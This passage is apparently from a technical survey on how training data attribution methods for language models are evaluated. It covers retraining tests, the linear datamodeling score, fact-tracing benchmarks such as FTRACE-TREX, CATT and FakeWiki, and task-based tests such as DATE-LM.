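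The computation required grows with the number of training examples but hardly with the number of queries, since each retrained model can process all of them. For *dattri*, a software library with a benchmark for attribution methods, Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) trained 5,000 models for each of two handwritten-digit classifiers, one per training image. With logistic regression, every method's scores correlated positively with the measured changes, and influence functions did best. With a three-layer neural network, no method worked well. The scores may have been wrong, or the measured changes may have been mostly noise.

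### When noise is larger than the effect

A model's output varies between training runs with the random starting parameters and the order of the examples. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, compared this variation with the effect of removing a single training example. They kept the datasets small enough to measure every pair of training and test images. One had 150 training and 900 test images of three handwritten digits, and the other had 500 training and 500 test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. They trained ten small networks on the full training set and, for each training image, ten more with that image left out. They kept the last five checkpoints of every run.

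For each pair, they tested whether the average effect differed from zero. The p-value is the probability of an average at least that far from zero if the training image had no effect. On CIFAR-10, the p-values averaged 0.69 when the starting parameters varied and 0.49 when only the order of the data varied. On the digits, the averages were 0.33 and 0.025. Some pairs showed a clear effect regardless of the random choices, but they were rare. Nguyen and colleagues advise trusting attribution only for such pairs, and argue that tests of attribution methods on the noisy pairs are unreliable too.

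Attribution scores also vary from one trained model to the next, though not always as much as the effects they estimate. On CIFAR-10, when the starting parameters varied, the average p-value was 0.36 for the cosine similarity of gradients and 0.69 for the true effects. A stable score can still be wrong, so Nguyen and colleagues compare both the mean and the variance of a method's scores with those of the measured effects.

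The usual remedy for noise is to train several models on each version of the data and average their outputs. If the output has a standard deviation of 0.5 between runs, the difference between two averages of R runs has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √(2/R). With fifty runs that include the encyclopedia article on Canberra and fifty that leave it out, the noise falls to 0.1, compared with the article's leave-one-out effect of 0.7. One document among millions might have an effect of only 0.01, and it would take 20,000 runs on each side to reduce the noise to half of that.

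Averaging also makes the test measure an example's expected effect over many possible training runs. Someone investigating a deployed model may instead want to know the example's effect in the one run that produced that model.

### Replaying a single run

In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) repeat training with the same starting parameters and the same batches, but leave one example out of a single update. They then measure the change in the loss on a validation example. Both runs use the same random choices, so the effects of those choices cancel out. Rounding and small irregularities in GPU calculations still added a small amount of variation.

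This gives a precise target for methods that follow the training run step by step. But the unrolling formula assumes plain gradient descent, and developers usually train language models with AdamW. This optimiser keeps running averages of each parameter's gradients and squared gradients and uses them to set its next steps, so leaving an example out of one update also changes the averages behind later updates. Deng and colleagues derived AdamW-influence, a formula that includes this effect, and compared it with the unrolling formula on models trained with AdamW. The table gives each formula's rank correlation with the measured changes at the highest and lowest learning rates they tried.

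| Model | Learning rate | Formula for gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit classifier | 10⁻³ | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Small digit classifier | 10⁻⁵ | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, further pretraining | 10⁻⁴ | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, further pretraining | 10⁻⁵ | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuning | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuning | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.33 | 0.67 |

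The mismatch between formula and optimiser is thus a large source of error, and researchers can remove it without a new theory of how networks learn. Most of the remaining error came from approximating a curved path with a straight line. Each training step adds some of this error, more at a higher learning rate, and the errors build up until training ends. For examples from the last few steps, the scores ranked the members of a batch almost perfectly. For Llama, the correlation of 0.67 required a learning rate twelve times lower than the one that gave 0.28, and training at a lower rate also changes the model less.

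Deng and colleagues also derived a way to estimate each score's error without retraining the model. On the digit classifiers, the estimate's rank correlation with the true error was between 0.83 and 0.89, so it could help identify less reliable scores.

Lee and colleagues found that rankings can differ greatly between runs, so a method can do well on this test and still describe only one run. The replay test and the averaged test therefore have different correct answers, and a method designed for one may do badly on the other.

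### Deleting the highest-scored examples

Deleting many examples at once usually changes the model more, which makes the effect easier to distinguish from noise. The removal test sorts the training examples by score, deletes the top k, retrains and measures how far the behaviour changed. For the same k, the method whose deletions cause the larger change does better. Bae and colleagues use this test on 100 test examples that a classifier labels correctly. For each one, they delete the k training examples with the most positive scores, retrain with different random choices, and check whether the retrained models misclassify it on average.

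This test needs a ranking of individual examples because the tester has to decide which ones to delete. The result depends only on which examples rank high enough to be deleted, not on the sizes of the scores or the order of the remaining examples.

Each query has its own ranking, so it needs its own retrained models. With 100 queries, five values of k and five runs for each, testing one method takes 2,500 models. Testing a second method means deleting different examples, so it takes another 2,500.

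Pan, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *DAUNCE*, use a lighter version that ranks the training examples for a whole test set. Their method trains many slightly perturbed models and scores a training example by how closely its loss rises and falls with the query's loss across them. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 mathematics examples, deleted 500 to 3,000 of them, and tested the retrained models on 2,000 problems that the model had solved before the deletions. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 20,000 instruction-following examples, deleted 5,000 to 17,500, and used 200 test prompts. On mathematics, removing the examples chosen by DAUNCE lowered accuracy more than removing those chosen by LoGra, however many were deleted. On instructions, LoGra did slightly better at 5,000 deletions, and DAUNCE did clearly better when more examples were deleted.

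The drop in accuracy is hard to interpret without comparing it with the drop from another method or from random deletion. Because the test set contains only problems that the model had solved, accuracy starts at 100 per cent and can only fall, and even retraining on identical data would probably lower it a little. The test is also meant to check the top of the method's ranking, but when the largest deletions remove 17,500 of 20,000 examples, the result depends heavily on which 2,500 the method left in.

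The removal test can also favour a method that estimates single-example effects badly. The two copies of the Canberra article, for example, have leave-one-out effects near zero. A method that estimated those effects perfectly would rank both copies low, so the removal test would delete other documents first and the retrained model would still produce the fact. BM25 would rank both copies near the top because they share words with the query, and a model retrained without them would no longer produce the fact. The removal test would therefore score BM25 higher, while leave-one-out retraining would score the other method higher.

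### The linear datamodeling score

Park and colleagues introduced the LDS in 2023 to measure how well scores predict the result of training on other versions of the dataset. For a query q and a method with scores τ₁ to τ_N, the procedure is as follows.

1. Draw M random subsets S₁ to S_M of the training set, each with a share α of the examples, often half.
2. Train R models on each subset, with different random choices in each run.
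3. Measure the output f for the query on every model, and average the R outputs for each subset. Call the average f̄ⱼ.
4. Add up the scores of the examples in each subset to get the prediction gⱼ = Σ_{i in Sⱼ} τᵢ.
5. Calculate the Spearman correlation ρ between the M averages and the M predictions.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for the other queries, using the same models, and average the results.

For one query, then,

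LDS(q) = ρ( {f̄₁, …, f̄_M}, {g₁, …, g_M} ).

Spearman correlation replaces each value with its rank before computing a correlation. It is 1 if both lists have the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and about 0 if they are unrelated. If every subset leaves out exactly one example, a subset's prediction is the sum of all scores minus the missing example's score. The LDS is then a leave-one-out test that compares order.

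Step 4 assumes that the effects of individual examples add up. According to Park and colleagues, Shapley values and datamodels assume this explicitly, while influence functions assume it implicitly, because they use a linear approximation in the examples' weights, which sums the examples' separate effects. The assumption is false even for the four-number model, where the separate effects of removing the 3 and the 10 add up to −1.67, but removing both changes the output by −2.5.

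The influence function nevertheless gets a perfect LDS on this model. In the LDS, a positive score must mean that including an example raises the output, so we reverse the signs of the predicted removal effects. The values 1, 2, 3 and 10 then have scores of −0.75, −0.50, −0.25 and 1.50. The table shows all six subsets of two values. Its last column shows a cruder method that scores the 10 at 1.50 and everything else at zero.

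| Subset | Output after retraining | Sum of influence scores | Sum when only the 10 has a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | −1.25 | 0 |
| 1, 3 | 2.0 | −1.00 | 0 |
| 2, 3 | 2.5 | −0.75 | 0 |
| 1, 10 | 5.5 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 2, 10 | 6.0 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 3, 10 | 6.5 | 1.25 | 1.50 |

The influence scores put the subsets in the right order, so the LDS is 1, even though the outputs differ by as much as 5 and the predictions by only 2.5. Multiplying all the scores by 100 would also leave the LDS at 1. The LDS therefore cannot show whether a method correctly estimates how much the loss would rise.

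The cruder method has an LDS of 0.88, even though it cannot rank examples 1, 2 and 3 against each other. A few examples with large effects can decide the order of most subsets. A high LDS is therefore weak evidence that a method ranks individual examples correctly, especially those with small effects.

Sometimes the failure of additivity does lower the LDS. Suppose the training set consists of two copies of the Canberra article and two unrelated documents, and the output is 1 if the model knows the fact and 0 if it doesn't. Of the six subsets of two documents, five contain at least one copy and give an output of 1. Scores of 0.5 for each copy and 0 for the other documents predict 1 for the subset with both copies, 0.5 for the four subsets with one copy, and 0 for the subset with neither. The LDS is about 0.77, and no other four scores would give a higher one, so part of any method's shortfall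 from 1 comes from adding the scores.

Noise also lowers the LDS. If random variation between runs is as large as the variation between subsets, a perfect predictor would reach a Pearson correlation of about 0.71 with one run per subset. With five runs per subset the limit is 0.91, and with twenty it is 0.98. Rank correlations behave similarly. Published LDS values are therefore hard to compare unless the experiments used the same data, the same share α and the same number of runs.

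The choice of dataset can affect scores more than the choice of method. In *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, AirRep's LDS averages 0.26 across four fine-tuning datasets but varies widely between them. On SafeRLHF, a dataset of safe and unsafe replies, AirRep reaches 0.46, and the untrained text encoder matches the best version of LoGra at 0.27. On the other three datasets, the untrained encoder stays below 0.02, while LoGra scores between 0.12 and 0.20. How well text similarity alone predicts the effects of retraining therefore depends heavily on the dataset.

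The LDS can also show which parts of a network supply useful gradients. Li, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, fine-tuned an image generator with a LoRA adapter, divided the adapter's parameters into 128 groups, and computed attribution scores from each group's gradients alone. The LDS varied widely between groups. A high LDS means that a group's gradients predict the effect of training images well. The scores are still for training images, so the LDS doesn't measure how much each group contributes to the generated image.

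The LDS depends least on a ranking of examples of the three tests. It ranks subsets of the training data and uses the scores of individual examples only to calculate a prediction for each subset. A method that predicts a group's effect directly, as AirRep does, could supply that prediction without summing individual scores.

### Large errors, useful separation

In Deng, Li and colleagues' benchmark, TRAK with 50 models had the best LDS on the three-layer network but a poor leave-one-out correlation. Noise may explain the poor correlation, since the effect of a single example is hard to measure. A 2026 theory of TRAK's errors offers another explanation.

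Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, compare TRAK's score with the true leave-one-out effect in two extreme cases. The query is either identical to a training example (the related case) or independent of the training data (the unrelated case). For n training examples, the true effect is about ‖β*‖²/n in the related case and at most about ‖β*‖/n in the unrelated case, leaving out smaller factors, where ‖β*‖ is the length of the vector of true parameters. Tong and colleagues assume this length is large, so the effect is many times bigger in the related case.

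The error from TRAK's linear approximation can be as large as the effect itself for both related and unrelated examples, so TRAK's values can be badly wrong and the exact ranking of examples can change. But the scores of related examples remain much larger than those of unrelated ones. The formula that replaces retraining adds an error about √n times smaller, which hardly matters.

The random projection can do more damage. If it shortens gradients from d entries to k, related scores shrink to about k/d of their original size and unrelated ones to about √(k/d). If k is d/100, related scores become 100 times smaller and unrelated ones 10 times smaller, so the gap between them narrows by a factor of 10. To preserve the gap, k has to be much larger than d/‖β*‖².

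Tong and colleagues checked this in simulations with a 200-parameter classifier. The table shows the 5th percentile of the related scores divided by the 95th percentile of the unrelated scores. If this ratio is above 1, the two groups are almost completely separate, and if it is below 1, they overlap.

| Quantity | Weak related score ÷ strong unrelated score |
|---|---|
| True effect | 1.66 |
| After the linear approximation | 1.49 |
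| TRAK, keeping 75% of the dimensions | 1.42 |
| TRAK, keeping 50% | 1.11 |
| TRAK, keeping 25% | 0.89 |
| TRAK, keeping 10% | 0.42 |

The linear approximation overestimated typical related effects by 60 to 80 per cent but barely reduced the separation. Similarly, the cruder method in the four-number example identified only the 10 and still reached an LDS of 0.88. TRAK's scores may be good enough to find influential examples and predict the order of random subsets, even if the scores themselves and their exact ranking are wrong.

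It is less clear how far the theory applies to language models. Tong and colleagues prove their main results for models with fewer parameters than training examples, but fine-tuned language models usually have far more parameters than examples. Shortening a billion-entry gradient to 10,000 entries reduces its length by a factor of 100,000, a far larger reduction than in the simulations. Experiments on CIFAR-10 gave results similar to those of the simulations, but they don't establish what happens at that scale.

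### What language model researchers can afford

An LDS experiment trains R models on each of M subsets, for a total of M × R training runs. Bae and colleagues use 100 subsets with 5 to 100 runs each, or 500 to 10,000 models, and average the correlations over up to 2,000 queries. Park and colleagues find that 100 to 500 models are enough for a stable estimate, because averaging over many queries evens out the errors in each correlation. If each subset holds half the data, training 100 models takes about as much compute as training on the full dataset 50 times, and training 500 models takes about as much as 250 full trainings.

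This much retraining is realistic for small models and short fine-tuning runs. The experiments below show how much retraining researchers have done, though the AirRep runs supplied training data for its encoder and were not a test.

| Experiment | Model and training data | Models trained |
|---|---|---|
| LDS in *dattri* (2024) | 10.7 million parameters, 3,921 passages of Shakespeare | 50 for the test, 50 more for computing scores |
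| AirRep's training data (2025) | Qwen2.5-0.5B, 1,000 fine-tuning examples per run | 10,000: 100 subsets from each of 100 samples of data |
| Removal test in *DAUNCE* (2025) | Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, 20,000 fine-tuning examples each | At least one for each of six removal sizes, per model and method |

On the Shakespeare model, influence functions exceeded the benchmark's time or memory limits, and only TRAK with several models did clearly better than chance. Pan and colleagues ran their removal test on language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, but measured the LDS only on a small image classifier. By 2026, researchers had scaled the replay test up to fine-tuning a 1-billion-parameter model, and Lee and colleagues ran their pretraining experiments on models of 86 and 152 million parameters.

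None of these experiments involved repeatedly pretraining a model with billions of parameters. Training is the largest expense in building such a model, and even 50 full trainings would multiply that expense by 50. Evidence from retraining therefore comes mostly from fine-tuning and small models, although many questions about training data concern the pretraining of large ones.

Sharing trained models reduces the computation needed for later experiments. Deng, Li and colleagues publish theirs, and because the training subsets are random, researchers can use the same models to test any number of attribution methods. Testing new queries or output functions only requires running the saved models again. Models from a removal test are much harder to reuse, because one method's ranking determined which examples to delete.

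## Testing scores against documents known to hold the answer

A test that takes less compute than repeated retraining checks whether an attribution method can find documents already known to contain the answer. The tester lists the training documents that state a fact, asks the trained model for the fact, scores every document against the answer, and checks how high the listed documents rank. Park and colleagues describe this task, called fact tracing, as identifying the training examples that cause a model to generate a given fact, but the benchmark they use checks whether a method retrieves examples that express the fact. Much of the disagreement over these tests arises because a document can express a fact without having taught it to the model.

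### Recall@N and mean reciprocal rank

Suppose a training set has ten documents, and three of them state that Canberra is the capital of Australia. A method ranks those three second, third and seventh. If N is the number of correct documents, then

Recall@N = (number of correct documents among the N highest-ranked) / N.

Here N is 3 and two of the top three documents are correct, so Recall@3 is 2/3. A random order would score 3/10 on average.

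The reciprocal rank depends only on the first correct document. Second place gives 1/2. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) averages this over the set of queries Q:

MRR = (1/|Q|) Σ_q 1/rank_q,

where rank_q is the position of the first correct document for query q. If a second query has a correct document in first place, the MRR over both queries is (1/2 + 1)/2 = 0.75. Moving the third Canberra document from seventh place to tenth would change neither measure.

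Recall at a fixed cut-off, such as Recall@10, has two definitions. Some researchers report the share of all correct documents that reach the top ten, and others report the share of queries with at least one correct document there. With a cut-off of three, the Canberra ranking scores 2/3 by the first definition and 1 by the second.

### FTRACE-TREX and the success of word matching

*Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first quantitative benchmark for fact tracing. Its main dataset, FTRACE-TREX, uses sentences from Wikipedia abstracts, each annotated with the facts it contains. Akyürek and colleagues blanked out the subject or object of a fact, which gave about 1.56 million training examples, and fine-tuned the language model mT5 to fill the gap. Each of the 31,479 queries asks for one fact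 in a standard wording, and every sentence annotated with that fact counts as correct.

Because mT5 had already seen Wikipedia in pretraining, it knew some of the facts before fine-tuning. Its loss on those facts starts near zero, so the gradients are tiny and give a gradient method very little information. Akyürek and colleagues call this saturation. To avoid it, they kept only queries where the right answer was not among the model's top three guesses before fine-tuning but was its first guess afterwards.

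Scoring every example would have taken too much computation, so the methods ranked a smaller set for each query. Each set contained all the correct sentences, BM25's top 100 results, 100 random examples with the same answer, and 100 other random examples. Leaving out wrong sentences can only inflate the other methods' MRR. BM25's MRR is exact because the set includes its top results.

BM25, which does not use the language model, reached an MRR of 0.78. Comparing hidden states gave 0.64, TracIn gave 0.49, and the best combination of those two methods gave 0.68. TracIn did better with checkpoints from before fine-tuning (0.62), when the model could not yet answer these queries, than with checkpoints from fine-tuning. A method can therefore do fairly well on this test using gradients from a model that has not learned the fact.

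The order of the methods changed on a second dataset, FTRACE-SYNTH, which uses invented entities. Each entity has four spellings, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity", so a query and a correct sentence often share fewer words. TracIn reached an MRR of 1.00 and hidden states 0.996, compared with 0.88 for BM25. Almost all of TracIn's top ten results were correct, but its Recall@10 was only 8 per cent because each fact had far more than ten correct sentences. The new dataset removed both saturation and much of the shared wording, so we cannot tell from this comparison which of the two had held the attribution methods back.

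### Stating a fact and influencing the model

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) directly tested how passages that state a fact differ from passages that influence the model. They pretrained a model with 8 billion parameters on C4, a collection of 365 million passages of web text, and used 5,415 facts as queries. They compared BM25 and a text-embedding model called Gecko with their own gradient method, TrackStar, which takes the cosine between compressed gradients after reducing the components that most queries in the task share.

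In one experiment, the methods ranked 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences with fact annotations. In another, they ranked all of C4, and a separate model judged whether each passage supported the fact. Both pools were far larger than earlier ones. TRAK's MRR fell from 0.40 with 300 wrong candidates per query to 0.001 with all 19.6 million sentences. Chang and colleagues attribute the poor result mainly to TRAK's output function and to its not scaling gradients to length one.

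The tail-patch test measures influence by training the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved passage and recording the change in the probability of the correct answer. The table gives the average change over each method's top ten results.

| Source of passages | MRR, Wikipedia | Tail-patch, Wikipedia | MRR, C4 | Tail-patch, C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotated correct sentences | – | +0.52% | – | – |
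| BM25 | 0.592 | +0.41% | 0.687 | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.620 | +0.31% | 0.636 | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90% | 0.338 | +2.11% |

BM25 and Gecko were much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the answer more. They even raised it more than the annotated correct sentences did, so a method that retrieved only those sentences would have scored perfectly on the retrieval test but lower than TrackStar on the influence test.

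However, the tail-patch measures influence imperfectly. It shows the effect of adding a passage after training, which may differ from the effect of leaving the passage out of training. It also suits gradient methods such as TracIn, which estimate the immediate effect of a training step. Still, Chang and colleagues note that Park and colleagues had found a similar result when fine-tuning a model on facts.

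Many of the influential passages gave the model partial evidence. When asked for the native language of a man with a Dutch name, the model could use a passage that gave his birthplace as Amsterdam. Other passages shared only a first name or the answer itself with the query, which could make the model more likely to guess that answer. For facts whose two entities appeared together in 100 to 1,000 passages of C4, nearly 40 per cent of TrackStar's top results supported the fact, and about another 40 per cent at least partly matched one of the entities. Some results were irrelevant, such as a gaming podcast for a question about where Cadillac was founded.

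As models grew and trained for longer, TrackStar ranked supporting passages higher, which brought the two measures closer together. The measures still differed widely, even for the largest model.

### Changing one property at a time

FTRACE-TREX and FTRACE-SYNTH differ in several ways, which makes it hard to explain why a method succeeds on one and fails on the other. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, built the Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT) to vary such differences one at a time. They used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, and trained three models for each version of the data.

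In the first task, Function Bindings, the model learns that a made-up function always returns the same made-up value. For example, f2 returns v2 for any number. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the training documents in seven genres, including tutorials, test suites and cheat sheets. The query "The output of f2(67) is" uses a phrase and an input that never appear in those documents, so the model cannot answer by repeating a sentence from them.

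Yu and colleagues varied the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50. In a second version of the data, they added one distractor for every fact document. A distractor is a single line that uses the query's wording but is about a different function, such as "The output of g2(31) is v2".

The second task, Rule Routings, teaches rules for sorting objects into two queues. For example, suitcases with a red strap might go to the Birch queue and all others to Cedar, regardless of their other three properties. The queries describe new combinations of properties and use nouns that the documents don't contain. This task has no distractors. It starts at three documents per fact because models trained on one answered only 55 per cent of the queries correctly, which is close to chance.

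The table shows Recall@N on Function Bindings with 50 facts. Random ranking would score 0.02 without distractors and 0.01 with them. Grad-Dot is the plain dot product of the two gradients at the final checkpoint.

| Method | 1 document per fact | 10 documents | 50 documents | 50 documents, with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK, gradients compressed to 4,000 entries | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
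| TRAK, gradients compressed to 126,976 entries | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| RepSim | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

Recall fell for both TRAK and EK-FAC as the number of documents per fact increased, while the number of facts mattered less. Much of TRAK's drop came from its random projection, since recall was 0.51 instead of 0.07 when the projection kept more entries. This fits Tong and colleagues' theory that heavy compression narrows the gap between related and unrelated examples. On Rule Routings, no gradient method exceeded 0.32, while BM25 scored 1.00.

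The experiment does not fully isolate redundancy, because the number of passes over each document changed with it. Every model trained on batches of ten documents for about 1,000 steps, or about 2,000 with distractors. A model with one document per fact therefore saw each document 200 times, while a model with 50 documents per fact saw each one four times.

A low score for one of 50 redundant documents may also be correct. Like either copy of the Canberra article, such a document may have a leave-one-out effect close to zero, but the benchmark still penalizes a method for ranking it below any document about another fact.

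The distractors raise a similar problem. Each one uses the query's wording and ends in the same value as the correct answer, so training on it could make that answer more likely. Whatever its effect on the model, CATT counts the distractor as wrong because it concerns another function.

### Evidence in a few tokens

Yu and colleagues traced the failures to the way gradient methods combine tokens, a problem they call dilution. The training loss for a document is the average loss over its tokens, so the document's score is an average of token scores. Only a few tokens may express the fact, and the rest add noise.

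The usual loss, cross-entropy, makes the problem worse. If the model gives the correct next token a probability p, the cross-entropy loss is −log p. An alternative is the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)). Their derivatives with respect to p are

d(cross-entropy)/dp = −1/p, and d(negative log-odds)/dp = −1/(p(1 − p)).

The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the model's parameters is 1 − p times as large as the gradient of the log-odds, where p is the probability the model gives the token. If the model predicts a token with probability 0.99, the cross-entropy gradient is a hundredth the size of the log-odds gradient. A model that has learned f2 well will predict v2 with near certainty in its training documents, so cross-entropy gives almost no weight to the token that states the fact. In one Rule Routings document, cross-entropy gave the highest scores to the names of items and ranked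 the document 1,499th out of 1,500. With log-odds, the words for the outcome scored highest, and the document rose to 12th.

The second part of the remedy is to average only the highest token scores in each document. Suppose a correct document has 240 tokens, of which ten score 1 and the rest 0. Its average is about 0.04. A distractor with 12 tokens that each score 0.1 has an average of 0.1 and ranks higher. If we average only the top ten scores, the correct document gets 1 and the distractor gets 0.1.

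For Grad-Dot on one model with distractors and 50 documents per fact, the two changes had the following effect on Recall@N.

| Loss | All tokens | Top ten tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Negative log-odds | 0.35 | 1.00 |

Across all three settings, the combined remedy raised the recall of six methods by 35 to 72 percentage points. But TrackStar still averaged only 0.13 with distractors, and on Rule Routings EK-FAC rose from 0.19 to 0.55, far below BM25.

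Document length also explains part of the failure with distractors, which have about 12 tokens each compared with about 240 for the fact documents. When Yu and colleagues kept every token but summed the log-odds scores instead of averaging them, Grad-Dot's average recall rose from 0.05 to 0.85 and EK-FAC's from 0.18 to 0.99. In TRAK, the factor Q, one minus the average probability of a document's tokens, also pushed the distractors to the top for every query, because it was nearly 0.2 for the distractors and about 0.008 for the memorised fact documents.

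Using log-odds in place of cross-entropy makes the scores harder to justify as estimates of a counterfactual effect. The derivation of the influence function uses the gradient of the training loss, which here was cross-entropy. Better retrieval alone would therefore not show that the scores had become better estimates of influence.

Yu and colleagues therefore also ran a removal test on FTRACE-TREX, averaging the results over eight retraining runs. At the largest number of deletions, using log-odds increased the drop in the model's accuracy from 8 to 40 per cent for TRAK. Using log-odds and selecting the top ten tokens increased the drop from 7 to 23 per cent for Grad-Dot and from 30 to 46 per cent for EK-FAC. These results are stronger evidence than CATT itself that log-odds helps to find documents that affected the model. Selecting the top ten tokens mattered much less here, changing the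 drop by six points at most.

It is also hard to choose how many tokens to keep. Rule Routings needed more than Function Bindings, and outside a benchmark there is no list of correct documents to tune the number against. Fine-tuning also damaged the models unusually badly. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 49.5 per cent in the original model to between 19.7 and 33.9 per cent in the three fine-tuned models that Yu and colleagues tested. It is uncertain how well the same settings would work on a model less damaged by fine-tuning.

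### Documents that look right but lack the answer

CATT's distractors copy the wording of the query. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, took a different approach and made wrong documents that closely resemble the correct ones. Their benchmark, FakeWiki, has 3,537 encyclopedia articles about invented people, places and other subjects, written by three language models. Each article has five short questions and several variants:

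- Paraphrases keep the facts but change the wording.
- Other variants start from the questions and answers and place the same facts in a new context.
- Anti-documents keep the topic, the name and much of the wording, but remove or alter the facts needed for the answers.

The first two kinds count as correct, and anti-documents count as wrong. Li and colleagues continued pretraining nine models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on the articles and variants but not the questions. They then asked each question plainly and in four altered forms: with words replaced by unrelated ones, placed in a role-play, surrounded by irrelevant text, and phrased indirectly.

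They compared 11 text-retrieval baselines with two methods of their own. SteerFuse compares the average hidden state of a document with vectors for the tokens in the model's answer, then combines the result with ordinary text similarity. ScoringModel is a small network that learns to match answers with documents from hidden states and text embeddings. It is trained with anti-documents as wrong examples and tested on articles left out of that training. Both methods compare using representations, so they are representation-level in meaning (a).

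Recall@10 here is the percentage of queries with at least one correct variant in the top ten, averaged over the nine models.

| Form of the question | Best text baseline | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| Words replaced | 39.1 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
| Role-play | 42.9 | 50.1 | 62.5 |
| Irrelevant text added | 36.7 | 47.0 | 59.2 |
| Indirect | 12.0 | 14.5 | 17.7 |

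All the methods did worse when the question was altered, and none did well on indirect questions, so a good result on plain questions doesn't reliably predict how a method handles other wording. ScoringModel had the highest average in every row, but it needs training examples that already pair answers with their correct documents. Its results show that a network can learn what this benchmark counts as support, but not that the network measures influence. SteerFuse needs no such training, although it scored only two points higher on average than the better of its two parts alone.

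Li and colleagues did not test gradient methods, so the FakeWiki results do not yet show how those methods compare with text retrieval when anti-documents are present. The researchers also caution that a high rank is evidence that a document supports the answer, but does not prove that the document caused it.

### Why BM25 wins some tests and loses others

BM25 beat the attribution methods on FTRACE-TREX and in Chang and colleagues' retrieval tests, but lost to them on FTRACE-SYNTH. It also lost in *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which replaced names in the documents with related but incorrect ones to reduce the shared wording. On CATT, it beat every standard gradient method.

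These results make sense given which words the query shares with the correct documents. BM25 gives more weight to rare words. In CATT, a function's name appears only in documents about that function, so it identifies them even though the rest of their wording differs from the query. The distractors share the phrase "The output of", but that phrase appears in half of the documents, so it carries little weight. In FTRACE-SYNTH, the invented entities have several spellings, which weakens the match between the query and the correct documents, and changing the names weakens it further.

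BM25's score mainly reflects how much a benchmark's answers depend on distinctive words. It is a useful baseline for retrieval, but scoring above or below it does not prove whether a method detects influence.

### What the list of correct documents assumes

Every test in this section relies on a finite list of correct documents known in advance. Invented facts make such a list possible, because the model cannot have learned them elsewhere. With real text, the list is often incomplete. FTRACE-TREX counts "Obama was born in Hawaii" as a source for that fact, but would generally leave out "Obama was born in Honolulu", from which a model could infer it. For C4, Chang and colleagues used a model to judge whether a passage supported a fact. They checked 100 passages the model had accepted and 100 it had rejected, and found 13 errors in the first group and 11 in the second.

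The list also leaves out documents that affected the answer without stating it, such as the passage about Amsterdam. A method that ranks one of these first gets a lower score, even if the passage did influence the model. Documents that contradict the answer are also difficult to score. *FASTTRACK* (2024) adapts a dataset of Wikipedia revisions in which one version of a passage supports a claim and another refutes it, and counts only the supporting version as correct. But a refuting passage may have greatly lowered the probability of the claim, and a method that ranks by absolute influence would be right to place it near the top.

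Recall@N counts all documents on the list equally. If 50 documents state a fact, each is worth 1/50 of the total, even if the model learned the fact mostly from five of them. As long as all 50 rank above the rest, their order and the sizes of their scores don't affect the result. MRR depends only on the rank of the first one. Neither measure therefore shows how much each document contributed, which someone dividing payments among authors would need to know.

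These limits may not matter much to someone checking where a claim might have come from, since a short list with one supporting document is already useful. Someone deciding which documents to delete to change the model's behaviour also needs evidence from retraining. For a target such as a refusal direction, no document states the answer the way an article states Australia's capital, so testers would first have to plant the concept in the training data.

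## Testing scores by what they are used for

People usually want attribution scores for a practical purpose, such as choosing training data or removing harmful examples, so a test can carry out that task and measure the result. Jiao and colleagues built DATE-LM around three tasks: selecting training data, filtering toxic or biased examples, and tracing facts. In each task, the method scores every training example against some reference examples, and the benchmark uses the scores to select a subset. It then checks either what the subset contains or how a model trained on it behaves. Selection requires one number per training example, so the benchmark cannot test a method that credits features or components unless someone converts its output into example scores.

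### Choosing training data

For pretraining, Jiao and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on FineWeb, a cleaned collection of web pages. At two points in training, they used each method to pick about 100,000 passages from a pool of a million, trained the model on those for 200 more steps, and averaged its accuracy on seven general tests. The reference examples came from LAMBADA, a dataset in which the model must supply the last word of a passage. They added random noise to the scores to keep the selection varied, and reported each method's results at the best of four noise levels.

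At the later point, after 30,000 steps, random selection gave an average accuracy of 49.83 per cent. BM25 and gradient cosine both reached 50.26, and RepSim reached 50.23. Repeating a run with another seed changes the average by up to 0.1, so these three methods are effectively tied. The best result, 50.63, came from a classifier that rates how educational a page is and uses no information about the model being trained. Including training, the classifier took 1.07 times as much computation as random selection, and gradient cosine took 11 times as much.

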